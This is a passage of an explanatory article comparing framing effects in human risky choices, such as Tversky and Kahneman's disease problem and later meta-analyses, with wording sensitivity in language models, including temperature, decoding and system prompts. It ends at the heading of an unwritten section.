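# Framing effects in the decisions of language models and of people

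## What is a framing effect, and how does a language model make a choice?

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same options and outcomes lead to different decisions. Psychologists have documented it in people since the early 1980s. Researchers now look for it in large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, because people and companies increasingly use these models to compare options and sometimes to pick one.

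The best-known example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). The two psychologists gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes against it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and a second group read them described as deaths.

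| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | A: 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | B: one chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody. Chosen by 28% |
| Loss (155 students) | C: 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | D: one chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 die. Chosen by 78% |

Under both Programme A and Programme C, 200 people live and 400 die. Programmes B and D are the same gamble. But the share of students choosing the sure programme fell from 72% under the gain wording to 22% under the loss wording. The framing gap, which is the share choosing an option under one frame minus the share choosing it under the other, was 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one wording (a between-subjects design), so the experiment did not show that any individual chose inconsistently. If the two groups were alike,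 though, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure programme under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Neither majority's choice is a mistake on its own. Both programmes in each pair save 200 people on average, and a person may reasonably prefer a certain 200 to a one-in-three chance of 600. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows for this preference. The theory weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, and utility need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. But the two majority choices are inconsistent with each other, because anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Theorists call this requirement description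 invariance, though *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* traces part of the effect to what each description leaves out.

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. That conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms, habits and character, which is one reason why two people can take the same sentence differently. Experiments on language models mostly use "frame" more narrowly, for the wording itself.

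### Risky choices, attributes and goals

By the late 1990s, findings conflicted on whether positive or negative wording had the stronger influence. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, attributed the conflict to researchers using the word "framing" for several different manipulations, and sorted the experiments into three types.

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where the wording changes how willing people are to take a risk. Attribute framing, which involves no gamble, describes one characteristic of a thing in a positive or a negative way and changes how people rate the thing. In an experiment by Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", but the difference shrank once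 they had tasted the meat. According to Kühberger, the usual explanation is that a positive label calls up positive associations.

Goal framing concerns whether a message urging people to act is more persuasive when it describes what they gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. Breast self-examination is a standard example. *Using behavioral economics to promote advanced directives for end of life care* cites an experiment by Meyerowitz and Chaiken in which the loss version was associated with stronger intentions to do the self-examination and with doing it more. Goal framing has the weakest support of the three types, since the meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews found very small and mostly insignificant effects.

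These distinctions also matter for research on language models, which uses "framing" in several senses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, note that an earlier study of GPT-3.5 by Suri and colleagues tested attribute framing, whereas their own scenarios offer a sure option and a gamble. A model that rates beef higher when it is described as lean rather than fatty may not also choose the gamble when outcomes are described as deaths.

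### Prospect theory

The leading explanation of the disease problem comes from an earlier paper, *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), which proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. The wording "200 people will be saved" makes it natural to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "400 people will die" makes it natural to start from no deaths and count losses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives saved, and the felt value of a loss is minus the square root of the number of deaths. The sure gain of 200 is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of 600 is worth only 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme.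 For losses, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths comes to −16.3, so they prefer the gamble. People are thus cautious over gains and take risks over losses. The theory also holds that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, but this doesn't affect the choice here because it multiplies both loss options by the same factor. The reversal comes mainly from the curve's shape, and partly from a tendency to give moderate and high probabilities too little weight.

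This pattern can cost people money as well as make their choices inconsistent. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 150 respondents made two decisions together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The most popular pair of choices, picked by 73%, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that only 3% picked gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and showed the two combinations to a different group of 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

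Prospect theory explains the direction of the shift much better than the variation around it. Kühberger observes that, read strictly, the theory predicts that everyone will take the sure gain and everyone will gamble on the loss, but about a quarter of each group in the original experiment did the opposite. The theory has no account of error, so it can't predict how much variation to expect. By contrast, nobody has a settled theory of why language models respond to frames, but the source of the variation in their answers is well understood, and an operator can largely switch it off.

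### From scores to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

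Suppose a question ends with an instruction to answer "A" or "B", A's score is higher than B's by 1, and all other tokens score too low to matter. At temperature 1, the model answers A in 73% of runs. That share falls to 62% at temperature 2 and rises to 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0.1, the model answers B about once in 22,000 runs.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest probability, however small its lead. This is called deterministic or greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model assigns 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". Sampling from those probabilities produces "eggs" and "butter" about equally often. Greedy decoding should produce "eggs" every time, though tiny rounding differences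 in the hardware can change the result when the probabilities are this close.

The temperature affects only the last step, from probabilities to an answer, while the wording of the question affects the scores earlier in the process. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are different strings of tokens, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that the model will give matching scores to matching options. A model that satisfies description invariance learned to do so in training.

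Training may well have taught models the opposite. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) hypothesizes that human language carries human judgment, so models acquired the bias when they acquired the language. This is plausible, and it would explain why a program with no lives or money of its own to lose treats losses differently from gains. However, the disease problem is famous and, as Chandramouli and Gernand warn, may appear in the training data. A model that reproduces the human pattern on the original text could be repeating text from its training, so experimenters often write new scenarios with the same structure.

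### What the model has in front of it

In a deployed product, the user's question is only part of the text the model works from. The developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and covers the product's purpose, tone and rules. The user message is what the person then types. The software joins the two into one sequence and marks where each begins, and the model computes its scores from the whole sequence.

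A frame can therefore come from the system prompt or from the user's message. The developer of a tool for emergency planners might use the system prompt to instruct the model to choose the plan that saves the most lives, or the plan that results in the fewest deaths. This wording would then precede every case, including cases the user described in neutral terms. Users can see and change their own wording, but they usually cannot see the system prompt.

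The text that determines a model's choice can also include what the model itself has written, and conversational and reasoning models differ in how much they write before choosing. A conversational model answers directly. In the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand, the answer was a single letter, so the choice rested on one draw from one set of probabilities. A reasoning model first works through the problem at length, and everything it writes becomes part of the text that determines its answer. If it writes "one third of 600 is 200, so the two options are equal on average", that line can influence the answer along with the original wording. Some models can work either way, depending on their settings. Chandramouli and Gernand switched off the thinking step in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that it would answer directly, like the other five models in their study.

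This distinction matters a good deal for risky choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people and found that the models fell into two clusters. Reasoning models mostly chose the option with the highest expected payoff, and their choices barely changed when the wording switched between gains and losses. Conversational models were sensitive to the wording. Some of the open models came in versions that were trained differently, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version with extra training in mathematics, and in these pairs the mathematical version fell into the reasoning cluster. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is probably the key difference. That fits the mechanism above, although a handful of pairs cannot rule out other differences in training.

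### Repetition and harm

If 1,000 people like Tversky and Kahneman's students answered the gain version of the disease problem, about 720 would choose the sure programme. About 220 would choose it in the loss version. In both versions, a sizeable minority chooses the option that the wording makes less popular, because people differ from one another and perhaps also because the same person does not always give the same answer twice.

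If one model receives the gain version 1,000 times at temperature zero, and decoding is as deterministic in practice as in theory, it will give the same answer every time. If the loss version makes the other option more probable, all 1,000 answers will switch. This repetition can also look like reliability. An operator who gets the same decision after submitting the same text twice has learned nothing about how a rewording would affect it, and Joshi and colleagues argue that testing a model on single deterministic runs hides this kind of fragility.

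The existing experiments do not settle how much this matters, in part because the models were mostly run with the randomness left on. Ge and colleagues put each prompt to each model ten times, and Chandramouli and Gernand ran each combination of scenario, version and experimental condition 30 times, both at temperature 1. Their percentages describe how often a model chooses each option when it samples, so working out what the same model would do at temperature zero requires a further inference.

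The claim to test is that the same sensitivity to wording may do more harm in a model than in a person, because a person's answer varies while a model at temperature zero repeats its own. The claim depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false: that models are at least roughly as sensitive to frames as people are, that removing the randomness makes the shift between frames larger and not just more repeatable, and that the decisions share enough wording for the errors to go in the same direction.

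## How strong and how stable are framing effects in people?

The 50-point gap in the original disease problem is a poor baseline for comparing people with language models, because most later experiments found a smaller effect. Averages over many experiments are a better baseline, but they differ, and none of them shows how consistently any one person responds to wording.

### The average effect

Researchers who combine experiments usually express the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers within each group. If they score the sure option as 1 and the gamble as 0, the standard deviation is about 0.5 when a group splits fairly evenly. The framing gap is then about half of *d*, so a *d* of 0.3 means roughly 15 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman's students showed a *d* of a little over 1.1.

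The first large meta-analysis, Kühberger's *The influence of framing on risky decisions* (1998), found a much lower figure, an average *d* of 0.31, from 230 effect sizes in 136 studies with nearly 30,000 participants. In *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect* (2018), Steiger and Kühberger reanalyzed the same data to correct for journals' preference for positive findings. They used the p-curve, a method that excludes statistically nonsignificant results and estimates the true effect from how small the remaining p-values are. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, but this one raised it to 0.52. One likely reason is that the method estimates the average effect only for experiments that reached significance. If some versions of the task produce large effects and others almost none, most of the significant results will come from the first kind, and the corrected figure will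 be too high for framing tasks in general.

A direct replication avoids the problem. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), better known as Many Labs, repeated the disease problem and a dozen other well-known experiments in 36 samples with about 6,300 people in total, and counted every sample whether or not the effect appeared in it. The result was a *d* of about 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of just under 30 points, a little over half of the original gap. This is probably the best single estimate of the effect for the disease problem itself.

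Two other meta-analyses found effects within this range. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, combined 51 studies from 1997 to 2003, with nearly 13,500 participants, and found a *d* of 0.44 for risky choices, 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for goal framing. The goal framing figure is hard to reconcile with the very small effects in the later meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants. They found a *d* of 0.50 when each participant saw only one version, but also evidence of publication bias. For choices like the disease problem, it is therefore reasonable to expect a gap of 15 to 30 points.

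Much of the spread comes from differences between tasks. Researchers have varied how much the options differ in risk, how people respond, whether each person sees one frame or both, and whether the problem is about health, business or gambling. According to Kühberger, most of these variations changed the size of the effect, but not dramatically, and the effect did not disappear. However, *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which the effect vanished when participants had to justify their choice in writing. The order of the options can also matter, as one large experiment found that people were more likely to pick whichever option came first. Because most experimenters list the sure option first, this would inflate the preference for it under the gain wording and hide some of the preference for the gamble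 under the loss wording.

### Low and high chances of winning

The gamble in the disease problem succeeds one time in three, and two theories make different predictions for gambles with a low chance of success. Cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of their original theory, predicts that the framing effect will reverse, with people gambling more under the gain wording than under the loss wording. Venture theory, by Hogarth and Einhorn, predicts only that the effect will shrink. A 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner favoured venture theory, because the effect was weaker at low probabilities but did not reverse.

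Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, tested this by giving 96 students in Paris an imaginary €50. The students had to choose between taking part of the money for certain and gambling the whole amount, with a 30% or a 70% chance of keeping it. For the certain option, the gain version stated how much they would keep ("you keep 15€") and the loss version stated how much they would lose ("you lose 35€"). The pie chart showing the gamble was the same in both versions. Each student made all four choices, but different groups began with different ones, so Gosling and Moutier could analyse the first choices alone, as a between-subjects experiment, and then all the choices together. In a second study, 48 other students made 40 choices each.

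| Choices compared | Chance of keeping the money | Gambled, loss version | Gambled, gain version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 70% | 79% | 29% | 50 |
| First choice only | 30% | 42% | 46% | −4 |
| All four choices | 70% | 74% | 43% | 31 |
| All four choices | 30% | 47% | 44% | 3 |
| Second study | 60% or 80% | 62% | 43% | 19 |
| Second study | 20% or 40% | 51% | 49% | 2 |

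The gap ranged from 19 to 50 points at the high probabilities, with no detectable effect at the low ones. The first-choice figures come from only 24 students per cell, so the 50-point gap is imprecise, but the same contrast appeared every time. Gosling and Moutier attribute this contrast to emotion. Half of the students in the second study rated how they felt just before choosing, and good feelings were associated with gambling only in the loss version with a high chance of keeping the money. On this account, the loss wording makes people gamble when they can look forward to winning, and a 30% chance is too low for that.

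However, the disease problem offers only a one-in-three chance of success and still produces a large effect. Gosling and Moutier suggest that this is because its two versions also word the gamble differently, whereas their own task showed the gamble as the same pie chart in both. A similar money task in *All framing effects are not created equal* (Zhen and Yu, 2016) makes that explanation doubtful. It also showed the gamble as a fixed pie chart, yet the 151 young adults in China whose choices were analysed gambled significantly more under the loss wording at every probability tested, including 20% and 40%. A low chance of winning can evidently remove the effect in some versions of the task, but nobody has established which ones.

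### Is susceptibility a personal trait?

The same average effect could arise if everyone is slightly sensitive to wording or if some people are very sensitive and others not at all. In the second case, susceptibility might be a trait, meaning that people who followed the frame in one problem would tend to follow it in the next.

Psychologists often measure susceptibility to framing with the Resistance to Framing scale. It contains seven risky choices and seven attribute problems, each in a positive and a negative version. People answer on a six-point scale, and their score is the average absolute difference between their answers to the two versions. Geiger, Vintr and Rachev (2022), in *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale*, gave it to 245 students in Bulgaria and 261 in North America, with about ten minutes of other tasks between the two versions. Its reliability, which would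 be 1 if the scores contained no measurement error, was 0.46 in Bulgaria and 0.51 in North America. Psychologists commonly ask for at least 0.7. Most of the problems barely correlated, so a student who shifted a lot on the disease problem did not predictably shift on the ground beef problem.

A framing effect can be strong even when its measured reliability is low. If a wording moved everyone by the same amount, the average effect would be easy to detect, but the differences between people's scores would be entirely noise. The sample and procedure may also have contributed to the low reliability. The students were a fairly uniform group who showed little framing on most problems, and some may have recognized the second version and repeated their earlier answer. Geiger and colleagues point to a newer scale by Berthet, who raised reliability from 0.15 to 0.74 by using eight problems instead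 of four and giving the two versions of each problem slightly different cover stories. By the standard formula, doubling the number of problems would raise reliability only from 0.15 to about 0.26, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as the new cover stories or a different sample.

Even a reliable score of this kind may not measure framing. The Resistance to Framing scale ignores the direction of a shift, so a person whose answers vary randomly between 2 and 4 gets the same score as one whose answers move from 2 to 4 whenever the wording is negative. Scoring only the expected direction would fit the theory better, but opposite shifts would then cancel out. Geiger and colleagues also did not check whether the scores agree with other measures of framing.

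Zhen and Yu carried out that kind of check on two other tasks. They recruited 159 adults and dropped eight who did badly on the control questions. Each participant completed the money task and a set of written scenarios, which started from a loss (disease and hostages) or a gain (a gold discovery). The wording shifted choices by 11.5 points in the money task and 10.2 points in the scenarios. But when Zhen and Yu compared the versions that other researchers use most, the life-and-death scenarios and the money task with a starting gain, the correlation between people's framing effects in the two was 0.056, which is indistinguishable from zero. With gains and losses combined, it was 0.167. Even within the same task, a person's effect in the gain setting correlated at only 0.164 or 0.178 with their effect in the loss setting.

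The low correlation between tasks most naturally suggests that people have little or no general tendency to follow the frame, but it could also be low because each task measures a person's susceptibility badly. If two tasks each had a reliability of 0.5, their scores would correlate at only 0.5 even if the underlying relationship were perfect. Zhen and Yu's scenario scores rested on eight choices per frame in each setting, which is not many for estimating a difference of ten points. Their result still supports their criticism of researchers who measure framing with one task, link it to a gene or a personality type, and then treat the result as applying to framing in general.

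Mandel and Kapler found no support for the popular hypothesis that intuitive thinkers follow the frame and deliberate thinkers resist it. They asked 190 students and 316 online workers to choose between keeping a third of a $600 investment for certain and a one-third chance of keeping it all, or between the same options worded as losses. The participants then filled in questionnaires that included measures of how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, how open they were to opposing evidence and how comfortable they were with numbers, as well as a short test of whether they could override a wrong first answer. None of these measures predicted who would make the choice that the frame favoured. Earlier studies had given mixed results. The experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship because each person made only one choice in one frame, and a person who takes the sure option under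 the gain wording may be following the frame or may simply dislike risk.

### How many people change their choice

Within-subjects experiments can tell those two people apart, because each person answers both versions. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that offered 160 Chinese students real money. In the gain version, the students could take 10 yuan or draw a ball for a one-in-three chance of 30 yuan. In the loss version, they began with 30 yuan and could give up 20 yuan or draw a ball for a one-in-three chance of losing nothing. The possible final amounts were the same in both versions.

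| Choices in the two versions | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option both times | 57 | 36% |
| Gamble both times | 52 | 33% |
| Sure option for gains, gamble for losses | 46 | 29% |
| Gamble for gains, sure option for losses | 5 | 3% |

About 68% of the students made the same choice both times. They differed mainly in whether they liked the gamble, which reflects their taste for risk and has nothing to do with the frame. The other 32% changed their choice, and nine in ten of them changed in the direction prospect theory predicts.

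Two features of the experiment make the 32% hard to generalize. Before choosing, all the students watched either a trailer for a horror film or news footage of child abuse, because She and colleagues were studying fear and anger, and no group was in a neutral mood. In both versions, the frightened students took the sure option more often than the angry ones did. The loss version also always came second, so if students became more willing to gamble as they went along, the result would look the same as a framing effect.

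*Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2023) reports an online experiment with many more comparisons per person. Each of 262 people saw 32 disease problems in both a gain and a loss version, in mixed order and with five seconds to answer. On average, they changed their choice on 11.3 of the 32 pairs, a flip rate of 35%. A laboratory experiment in the same paper gives 67%, but the counts behind that figure don't match the number of pairs in the design, so the online figure is safer. The online sample was unusually attentive, since more than 1,000 of the 1,327 people who accepted the task gave up early or failed an attention or control question.

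Participants varied widely around this average, with counts from 0 to 32 and a standard deviation of 10. If everyone had the same 35% chance of changing on every pair, the standard deviation would have been about 2.7, so people differed consistently in how often they changed, at least within one sitting and one kind of problem. A person who answered at random would have changed on about 16 pairs, so anyone who changed on all 32 must have been following the wording or some other rule. Thinking styles and attitudes to risk again did not predict who changed most often. These results are compatible with Zhen and Yu's weak correlations, because people can approach one set of problems consistently without approaching a different task the same way.

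Seeing both versions may also change how people behave. In Gosling and Moutier's high-probability condition, the gap was 50 points on the first choice and 31 points across all four choices. People who notice they are answering the same question again may repeat their answer to appear consistent. LeBoeuf and Shafir, cited by Geiger and colleagues, argued that such experiments measure whether people can stay consistent across frames, not whether they can resist the first frame they see. A doctor or an investor normally sees only one frame, so the between-subjects gap is more relevant for judging how far a wording would move a real decision.

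### Asking the same question twice

Some of the people who change their choice between two frames would have changed it even if the frame had stayed the same. An experimenter has to repeat the question unaltered to measure how often this happens. Economists did this in the 1980s and 1990s to learn how much error to allow for when testing theories of choice.

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994), 80 people made the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two separate occasions, knowing that one of their choices would be played out for real money. About a quarter of their answers changed. Camerer, in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989), had found that just under a third of answers changed when he repeated a choice. The wording was the same both times and each person's answers were compared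 only with their own, so neither framing nor differences between people can explain these reversals. They are probably most common when the two gambles seem about equally good.

A group percentage doesn't show this kind of variation. When 72% of students choose the sure programme, it could be that 72 in every 100 would always choose it and the other 28 never would, or that every student has a 72% chance of choosing it each time. If the experimenter asked again, nobody would change their answer in the first case, while about 40% would in the second (2 × 0.72 × 0.28, assuming the two answers are independent). A reversal rate of a quarter suggests something in between, where people have real preferences but do not always act on them.

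The 32% and 35% in the framing experiments are 7 to 10 points higher than this quarter, but the frame may not account for all of that difference, because the gambles, the participants and the time between the two answers also differed. Students who answer twice within a few minutes are more likely to remember their first choice than people who come back on another day.

The direction of the changes gives a better estimate. Wavering should produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, while a framing effect should push most of them the same way. In Wyszynski and Diederich's online experiment, people chose the gamble in 45.8% of the loss problems and 34.5% of the gain problems, a gap of 11 points. With the flip rate of 35%, this implies that people followed the frame on about 23% of pairs and went against it on about 12%. If wavering accounts for the 12% and for a similar share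 in the other direction, it explains about 24 of the 35 points, and the frame explains the other 11. The 24 points are close to Hey and Orme's quarter, but the match may be a coincidence, and the loss wording may make some people more cautious. In the experiment by She and colleagues, only 3% went against the frame, so wavering can explain little of the change there.

A firmer answer would require asking the same people each question more than once, both within a frame and across frames. Zhen and Yu's money task did this by presenting every combination of amount and probability twice in each frame. However, their analysis used only the overall share of gambles and did not count how often a person's two answers to the same problem in the same frame differed.

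## When is it a mistake to let the wording change the answer?

Even when an experimenter has separated framing from ordinary wavering, the shift that remains is not necessarily a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought it was. As the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie recount in *Framing Effects*, Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that every theory of rational choice must include description invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same decision. They called it "so basic that it is tacitly assumed". Spelled out for the disease problem, the argument has four steps:

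1. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same programme and give the reader the same information.
2. What makes a programme better or worse is what happens to the 600 people and how likely it is, whatever words someone uses to report it.
3. The decision-maker's values rank one of the two programmes on offer above the other.
4. The same programme is therefore better under both wordings, and anyone who switches chooses the worse one under one of them.

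McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that letting the wording change the answer is often not a mistake, because frames can carry different information and because people's values don't always rank the options. They also note that it isn't a mistake when the options are exactly tied. In the disease problem, a person who cares only about the average number of lives saved has no reason to prefer either programme, and loses nothing by switching.

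### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

The two wordings are equivalent only if the numbers are exact, since exactly 400 of 600 people die when exactly 200 survive. But Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that people often use a number as a minimum. Someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may have $25. Read this way, "200 people will be saved" means the sure programme might save more people than the gamble does on average, and "400 people will die" means it might save fewer. It would then be sensible to choose the sure programme under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

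In a 2014 experiment, Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked them what the number in the sure option meant. Of those asked, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read the number as a minimum. When Mandel completed the description ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share reading it as a minimum fell to 24% and the frame did not affect people's choices. This is suggestive, but people were asked about the meaning after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice.

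A more direct test is to put the word "exactly" in front of the number. Mandel did this in another experiment, which Simmons and Nelson re-examined in *Exactly* (2013). With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme in the gain version and 26% in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each condition, the reduction could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses the wording with "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration, had found that 63% chose the sure programme in the gain version and 25% in the loss version, among 250 people over two years.

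The best evidence on complete descriptions comes from *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026). In its experiment, 1,697 American adults each made four choices in one frame.

| Description of the options | Gambled, loss version | Gambled, gain version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: the sure option mentions only the saved or only the lost | 47.5% | 23.8% | 24 |
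| Complete: both options mention the saved and the lost | 34.9% | 25.0% | 10 |

The comparison of complete descriptions involved 477 people, while the earlier studies that found no effect typically had fewer than 100. More than half of the usual gap seems to come from what the standard wording leaves out. The "at least" reading isn't necessarily the cause, since a description that mentions only survivors also sounds more cheerful. The other 10 points remain when readers see both numbers, so misreading is a poor explanation for them.

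### What a choice of words gives away

A listener can also learn different things from two descriptions that agree in every number. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie distinguish logical equivalence, where each description is true whenever the other is, from information equivalence, where the listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They call it information leakage when the listener can learn something relevant from that choice.

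In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people read about a research team that was very impressive or very unimpressive, then described its record to a manager. They were more likely to report the number of successes rather than failures when the team was impressive. A manager who hears "30 of 50 projects succeeded" therefore has some reason to think better of the team than one who hears "20 of 50 failed". In another experiment, the researchers gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then place "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but people asked for the half-empty cup more often chose the one that had been full, because they took "half-empty" as a clue to the cup's history.

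These inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and colleagues (2017) about a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". One group rated the player as more valuable when they read "made". A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower when they had read "made". A third group read the full record, 40% made and 60% missed, together with one guess from the second group. They rated the player as more valuable when the guess came from someone who had read "made", although they had all read the player's record in the same words. In a follow-up, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect for the player but the usual effect for a medical treatment, presumably because they already knew how well a typical player shoots.

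Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an explanation of attribute framing in which "75% lean" implies that ground beef is usually less lean than that. The usual explanation is that positive labels call up positive associations. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, concludes more generally that if a frame is implicit testimony, a rational listener should take it into account. How much weight the frame deserves depends on the speaker. A butcher who prints "75% lean" on every packet is trying to sell beef, so the label is poor evidence about how it compares with other beef.

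Information leakage is a much weaker justification for the framing effect in the disease problem. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so a defender would have to show that a speaker who talks about lives saved is recommending the sure programme. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this.

### When values do not settle the choice

Suppose a person values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price in mind. They may have no preference between the hat and $14, and still have none between the hat and $15. Economists call such preferences incomplete. If the hat and $14 were exactly tied, the extra dollar would make the person prefer the money. If the wording leads someone with incomplete preferences to take the hat one time and the money another, neither choice is worse by their own values, and McKenzie and colleagues see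 no error in either.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a stronger claim about conflicts between values. A well-known example is Sartre's student, who is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Each description of his choice, as a duty to his country or as a duty to his mother, brings out a real reason. Bermúdez argues that a rational person should be able to take up both perspectives and compare them, and that in such a conflict it can be rational to prefer different options under different frames. He applies this to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but not to simple risky choices. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that many of the classic experiments may also show rational framing effects.

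Critics have replied that the student's preferences do not really conflict, because each holds only if other things are equal. He prefers fighting as far as his country is concerned and staying as far as his mother is concerned. Another reply counts the frame as part of the option, so that fighting-as-duty and fighting-as-desertion are different options. That keeps the standard theory intact, but if every change of words creates a new option, no change of answer could violate description invariance. A more practical difficulty is that Bermúdez's rational chooser has considered both frames, whereas someone who sees only "400 people will die" has considered only the one the writer selected.

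Choices that are harmless individually can also leave people worse off when combined. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money decisions, the most popular combination was $10 worse than another, whatever happened. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such combinations are errors but doubt they are common outside the laboratory.

People's own opinions don't settle the dispute either. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that respondents who see their conflicting answers wish to be consistent, but they published no figures. Frisch (1993), whom McKenzie and colleagues cite, asked people whose choices differed between the two versions of the disease problem whether the versions should be treated the same, and 69% agreed in one experiment and 47% in another. McKenzie and colleagues then gave people arguments for and against description invariance, which barely changed their views. Those results are unpublished,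 and the experiment on risky choice counts only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question.

### The same test for a language model

A model trained on human writing has probably absorbed some of these regularities, including that speakers tend to use negative wording for things they think are bad. This can help it respond to what a user needs. A user who writes that a treatment "kills 15% of patients" may be frightened, or may have heard that 15% is unusually high, and a good answer might address that, while a user who writes that 85% survive may need a different answer.

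Suppose hospital software labels the outcome of every treatment "mortality", as in "mortality: 15%", because a programmer once gave the field that name. Nobody chose the word for this treatment, so it isn't evidence about how the treatment compares with others. A model that becomes more pessimistic because of the word is making a mistake, although the same inference would be reasonable in conversation. The sentence can be identical in both settings, so the model may be unable to tell them apart unless the operator explains where the wording came from.

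Research on a looser kind of framing supports the idea that some sensitivity to wording is appropriate. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) describes 400 short openings that add social context or pressure to an instruction without changing the task. The most effective types of opening were largely the same across model families and sizes, and the paper concludes that this susceptibility is "not necessarily a flaw". These openings don't change how the options are described, so the result doesn't show that it is harmless for answers to shift between gain and loss wordings.

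Tests of models also need truly equivalent versions. In an outbreak scenario used by Chandramouli and Gernand, for instance, the two versions may not be exact complements.

A model decides on someone else's behalf, so whether its choice is a mistake usually depends on that person's goals rather than the model's values. If an operator tells a model to save as many lives as possible on average, the two programmes in the disease problem are tied, and switching between them breaks no instruction. If the gamble's chance of success rises from one in three to 40%, it saves 240 people on average, against 200 for the sure programme. A model that still takes the sure programme under the gain wording is then making a mistake, because it saves 40 fewer people on average. Experiments with tied options are good at detecting sensitivity to wording, but they can't measure how much that sensitivity worsens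 the outcome for an operator with this goal.

### Less biased does not mean better

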